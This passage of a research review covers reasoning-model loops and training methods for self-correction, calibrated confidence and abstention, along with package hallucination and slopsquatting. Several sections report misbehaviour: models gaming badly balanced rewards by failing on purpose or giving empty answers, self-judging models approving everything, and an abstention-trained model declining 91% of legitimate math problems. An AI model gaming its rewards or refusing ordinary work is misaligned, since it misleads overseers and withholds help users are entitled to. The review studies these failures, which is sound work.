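Without a penalty, the edits mostly changed the wording of the loops. They roughly halved the number of replies that ended in repetition, from 43 to 22 across the two models. But the number of replies in which the model was still correcting itself rose from 23 to 55, and fewer replies ended on their own.

A penalty of 1.15 helped more replies to end, especially in the 26B model. Most of the improvement came from the penalty alone, which raised the number of replies that ended from 30 to 47 across both models. Adding the edit raised it to 54. The other 42 still reached the limit, and a reply that ends may contain wrong titles.

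Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that suppressing repetition can't supply a missing fact. If a model hasn't learned an episode's title, making one wrong title less likely only leads it to produce another title or restart the search. They say the remaining loops are consistent with gaps in the models' knowledge, but they didn't test that cause directly.

Results on the constellation prompt suggest that missing facts are only part of the explanation. With the 4,000-token limit and no penalty, the original 31B model gave a complete list in five of eight replies. The edited model did so in only one, and in the others it no longer finished its alphabetical check. The original model could evidently recall the names, so the edit seems to have damaged a useful way of determining when the list was complete.

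An attempt to target self-correction in the 26B model had a similar side effect. Switching off experts that were active during doom looping removed some late repetition but caused loops in five of eight replies to the Pokémon prompt. The same experts may help the model check its work in general.

### Training at the token where a loop starts

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes Antidoom, a method that finds the token that starts a loop and trains the model to prefer a sensible alternative there. Antidoom uses loops the model has produced, whereas DITTO trains on artificially repeated sentences. The company reports that Antidoom cut looping in an early version of one of its models from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and programming prompts.

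Lazaridis and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B with 400 prompts and compared it with an edit to 100 neurons. The results in the table come from Antidoom's own loop detector.

| Version | Replies with a loop | Replies that ended by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 |
| Neuron edit | 104 | 166 |
| Antidoom training | 0 | 189 |

The training removed all the detected repetition, but 113 of the 181 replies that had originally looped still ran to the length limit. Some may have been making progress when the limit cut them off, while others may have continued the self-corrections in new words.

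The trained model's scores on seven general tests stayed about the same or improved, but longer training lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 88% to 15%. In Gemma 4 E4B, where the procedure produced far fewer training examples, the number of loops did not fall.

### Rewarding the part of a solution that was right

Lee and colleagues developed DASH, the training method in *Know When to Stop*, to make final answers more accurate in reasoning models that find a right answer and then abandon it. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a whole attempt if its final answer is wrong, which also makes the model less likely to produce the correct working that came earlier.

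DASH splits an attempt at each point where the model commits to an answer, and compares each answer with the known solution. For example, a model might change its answer three times while calculating 17 × 23, which is 391.

| Part of the working | Usual training | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first answer, 391 | Less likely | Slightly more likely |
| From 391 to 381 | Less likely | Less likely |
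| From 381 back to 391 | Less likely | More likely |
| From 391 to the final answer, 381 | Less likely | Less likely |

The method gives less and less credit for confirming the same right answer repeatedly, because rewarding each confirmation in full would encourage needless checking.

After training with DASH, Lee and colleagues measured repetition, hedging, abandonment and contradiction to see how the model's reasoning had changed. DASH doesn't score any of these during training. They measured repetition by comparing the five-word sequences in different stretches of the text. For the other three, they counted phrases, such as "wait" for hedging, "let me try another" for abandoning an approach and "can't be right" for contradiction.

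The main test used a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model and four sets of math problems. The table compares the same reinforcement learning method with and without DASH.

| Average across the four sets | Without DASH | With DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases per 100 tokens | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Abandoned approaches per solution | 1.80 | 1.07 |
| Contradiction phrases per solution | 0.85 | 0.96 |
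| Accuracy | 58.13% | 59.45% |

Solution length changed by only 0.03%, so DASH did not make the model stop sooner. It did change how the model reasoned and slightly improved its answers. The gain was uneven, as accuracy rose by 4.1 points on one set but fell by 2.8 points on the AIME 2025 problems.

Lee and colleagues interpret the extra contradictions as a sign that the model was finding and fixing more of its errors, but their results only partly support this. Contradictions became more common on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell, and less common on the set where accuracy rose most.

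DASH needs problems with known answers, and it helps by making good reasoning more likely. A question such as which month an obscure bridge opened leaves little to reason through, so DASH could only reward a lucky guess.

### Skipping needless checks

Reasoning models also spend many tokens confirming results that are already right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in solutions to math problems. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, about 85% to 95% of the checks of earlier results found no error and changed nothing.

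One method tries to skip unnecessary checks while the model is working. It uses a collection of 10,000 past checks, each labeled by whether it corrected an error. When a small classifier detects that the model is about to check something, the software finds the 30 most similar cases in the collection. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking and that it should proceed.

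The table shows average results on five sets of mathematical problems. For each setting, it gives accuracy and the change in length.

| Model | No change | Skip every check | Skip selected checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6%, 11.4% shorter | 81.4%, 8.6% shorter |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2%, 11.0% shorter | 65.8%, 7.8% shorter |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2%, 12.7% shorter | 83.5%, 8.9% shorter |

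The selective method usually shortens replies by 8% to 9%, with average accuracy within one point of the original. According to the paper's abstract, it reduces tokens by up to 20.3%, but in the detailed results that figure comes from skipping every check with Qwen3-8B on one set of problems, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The selective method saved 16.8% on the same problems.

The wording of the inserted sentence matters. When Long and colleagues inserted only "No need to check", the model sometimes replied that it would check anyway, which triggered the same message again and created a new loop. A firmer sentence worked better but didn't prevent this entirely, so they also made the software wait three steps before intervening again.

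These tests measured checks in mathematics, and most of those checks confirmed a correct result. In a seahorse reply, suppressing "wait, that's a fish" would shorten the reply but leave the fish as the answer.

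## Training and tools for answering under uncertainty

A detector can cut off a loop about the Harrowmere Bridge, but the user still needs a reply. Developers can train a model that hasn't learned the month to say "I don't know", or to say "March" with an honest estimate of how likely that is to be right. They can also let the model look the month up, which is the only one of these methods that supplies a missing fact.

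### Teaching a model which facts it lacks

Each model has learned different facts, so the questions a model should decline vary from one model to another. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a model's own mistakes to identify them. They asked the model every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the right ones. Then they trained it on the right answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" where it had not.

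A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge, because a model that answers "June" a quarter of the time might do so on that attempt. The training would then teach it to express certainty about a guess. In a second version, the researchers asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally worked better, but it would mark the question of whether a seahorse emoji exists as sure, because a model that wrongly answers yes every time shows no variation.

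The researchers scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the correct ones. On factual questions about subjects missing from the training set, LLaMA 13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary training. The smaller LLaMA 7B did worse with R-Tuning, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This applies the 50% confidence target described earlier to training, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

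The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the replies that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If three replies are wrong and one abstains, the average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. If two are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. If abstentions also earned −1, all four replies in the first case would tie, and the model would learn nothing from them.

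This method does not need a list of questions the model cannot answer, but the researchers made one by sampling 256 answers to each question and listing those for which none was right. Adding a reward of 1 for abstaining on the listed questions made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the list stayed the same while the model's knowledge changed during training.

The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, which the model answered without consulting documents. The R-Tuning row shows results for the researchers' own variant of the method, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to every question on the list.

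| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning variant | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with rewarding only right answers, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also reduced right answers by about one sixth. For Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced right answers by about a third.

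A developer can adjust this tradeoff by changing the reward for abstaining. The next results are for Llama on CRAG, the question set used for training, with documents provided.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a right answer to the user, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

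Training a model to abstain can also make it decline too often. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama solved 83% without such training. The version trained with R-Tuning declined 91% of the problems, although its training had covered only factual questions. The version trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a habit of saying "I don't know".

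### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention hides the difference between a 5% guess and a 45% one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a percentage. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one costs 0.81.

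If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true chance earns the most. The table shows this for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
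| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², so it also does best by choosing its most probable answer. In the bridge example, the model's estimates of 66.5% for "March" and 24.5% for "June" give expected rewards of 0.44 and 0.06.

Both parts of the formula are necessary. A reward for calibration alone would penalize the honest 60% answer by 0.24 on average, but would not penalize a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried such a reward, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence.

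Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that squared error must not count more than correctness in the reward. If it counted double, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being correct would earn −0.12 on average, and the model would do better to fail on purpose. They report that models exploited badly balanced rewards on some questions in practical datasets.

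Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions with accompanying paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. Each cell compares ordinary right-or-wrong training with RLCR.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, similar to training | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
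| TriviaQA | 62.2% → 60.8% | 0.38 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% → 12.1% | 0.88 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |

RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly and made the model's stated confidence far more useful. That confidence was still much too high on SimpleQA, where the facts are obscure and the model was usually wrong. Outside the training domain, the model could also give high confidence to contradictory answers on different attempts, such as 80% to March on one and 70% to June on another.

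*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the reward to several answers in one reply. If only one can be right, their confidences must not add up to more than 100%. A reply such as "March, 60%; June, 30%" could replace a loop between the two months, although this kind of training hasn't been tried on loops.

RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. Answering "I don't know" with 0% confidence gets no reward, while an unlikely guess with accurately stated low confidence gets a small reward on average. The user or the software therefore has to decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

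### Confidence training in 2026

Later experiments give stronger evidence that RLCR improves calibration than that it helps models tell right answers from wrong ones. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on six other sets of questions, three of which ask for short facts. Qwen2.5 7B had an average ECE of 0.50 after ordinary training and 0.20 after RLCR, but its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, barely above guessing. Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.66.

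Lee and Lee's own method asks the model for a second confidence value for its reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two values when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This lowered the ECE further, to 0.16 and 0.17 for the two models, but left the AUROC of Qwen2.5 7B at 0.54.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on factual questions from TriviaQA with a reward like RLCR's, and the attempt failed altogether. After 437 steps, the model's average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little tuning, so the result shows only that the method can fail without careful tuning.

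*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces, and these models kept producing the same few confidence percentages for a given question. If every attempt gives 95%, the model never receives the higher reward that 40% would have earned. In these experiments, RLCR improved the ECE but worsened the AUROC as training went on. Supervised training beforehand doubled the number of different percentages per question and improved both measures.

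Training a model's confidence can also interfere with its answers. When Damani and colleagues combined supervised training with RLCR on mathematics, accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote a seemingly random number in the answer field, much like the answer thrashing in Claude. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

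### Training revisions that are worth making

A model that revises its answers must avoid spoiling right ones and making changes that fix nothing. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed both failures in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems at first, but only 41.4% after being asked to correct any errors. It spoiled right answers to 15.8% of the problems and corrected wrong answers to 4.6%.

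Training on examples of good revisions mostly taught the model to keep its first answer. In one version, which included examples where both answers were correct, the second attempt never changed a wrong answer to a correct one or a correct answer to a wrong one. Rewarding correct second answers led to the same result, because a model can earn that reward by solving the problem on the first attempt and copying its solution.

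Their method, SCoRe, works in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from what it wrote before training. This makes it hard to earn the reward by improving the first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(c₂ − c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The table uses an α of 2 as an illustration.

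| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3 across both attempts, while two right answers earn 2. This could teach a model to answer wrongly at first so that it can then correct itself. That apparently didn't happen, since first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

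After SCoRe training, the model's second attempts were 64.4% accurate, 23 points higher than the original model's. About 14 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which now happened on 1.4% of the problems, and 7 came from better first attempts. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, so SCoRe mainly taught it when to keep its first answer.

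Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, made that decision explicit. Their model first judges its own answer and writes a new one only if it finds an error. Training rewards it separately for right answers and right judgements. On mathematics problems, a small Qwen model improved from 62.2% to 65.2% with this method, compared with 61.9% to 63.9% with SCoRe. But simple training on two attempts took the same model from 62.1% to 64.0%, so SCoRe's special stages brought no advantage here. (The researchers had to rebuild SCoRe themselves, which may have affected its results.)

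PAG needs an answer key during training because a model rewarded according to its own judgements can raise its score by approving everything, a failure that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls "always-yes collapse". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that, with reliable labels, training a model only to judge its own answers also improved the answers. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model whether, when and how to revise while it is still writing, which is closer to the situation in a self-correction loop.

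These gains depend on the model being able to find a better answer. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that models with weak reasoning in Korean did not learn to correct their mistakes in that language when trained with reinforcement learning. A model that never learned when the bridge opened would presumably have the same difficulty.

### Looking it up

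A search can prove that something doesn't exist only if the list being searched is meant to be complete. Unicode publishes a complete list of emojis, so searching it shows whether there is a seahorse emoji. The bridge is harder to check because there is no complete register of the world's bridges. If a search finds nothing, the bridge may be imaginary, or it may be real but missing from the pages searched.

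Retrieved documents alone don't stop a model from guessing. In Wei and colleagues' tests, giving documents to Llama without TruthRL training raised the share of questions it answered correctly from 32.1% to 37.7%, but the share it answered incorrectly also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it declined fewer questions. With both documents and TruthRL, it answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% incorrectly. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, even the model with both gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

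Performance drops sharply when the search misses the right page. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues measured this in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) with a small model of 1.7 billion parameters. It scored 86.1 out of 100 when the search results included the relevant passage and 54.3 when they did not.

The same researchers trained a second model on text with most names of people, places and organisations replaced by labels such as "PERSON184". This model learned almost no facts about named things, so it had to rely on the passages. It scored 89.4 with the right passage and 62.7 without it. On one set of factual questions, it was more accurate than the first model (44.9% against 35.7%) and abstained more often (19% against 11%). However, it can answer almost nothing without a search. Both models are tiny by current standards, so larger assistants may use evidence differently.

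A search can help only if the assistant starts one. An assistant would be safer searching whenever a user asks whether an emoji, a book or a piece of software exists, however confident the model is. A rule to search whenever the model is unsure would not trigger a search about the seahorse emoji, because the models Vogel tested were sure of their answers.

Search results can also conflict. A search for the seahorse emoji finds Unicode's list, which doesn't include one, as well as forum posts by people who remember using one. A model that counts pages could accept the false memory. It should trust the list however many people remember the emoji, because Unicode decides which emojis enter the standard.

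### Packages that don't exist

Programmers install ready-made software, called packages, by typing their names, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues reported in 2025 that this was true of 19.7% of the packages recommended by the models they tested. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and together the models made up more than 205,000 names.

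Trying to install a package whose name a model invented usually fails. But anyone can register the unused name on a public registry and attach code to it, a practice known as slopsquatting. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended a package called "huggingface-cli", which is the name of a real command provided by a package with a different name. Lanyado registered the invented name with an empty package, and it was downloaded over 30,000 times within three months. The name also appeared in the instructions for a research project at Alibaba. An attacker could have used it to distribute harmful code, although as of July 2026 there were no reports of a real attack of this kind.

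A registry lookup catches an invented package only until someone registers the name. After Lanyado uploaded "huggingface-cli", the name would have passed this check. A coding assistant should therefore also compare the name with the software maker's installation instructions, or install only from a list of packages and versions that a person has checked.
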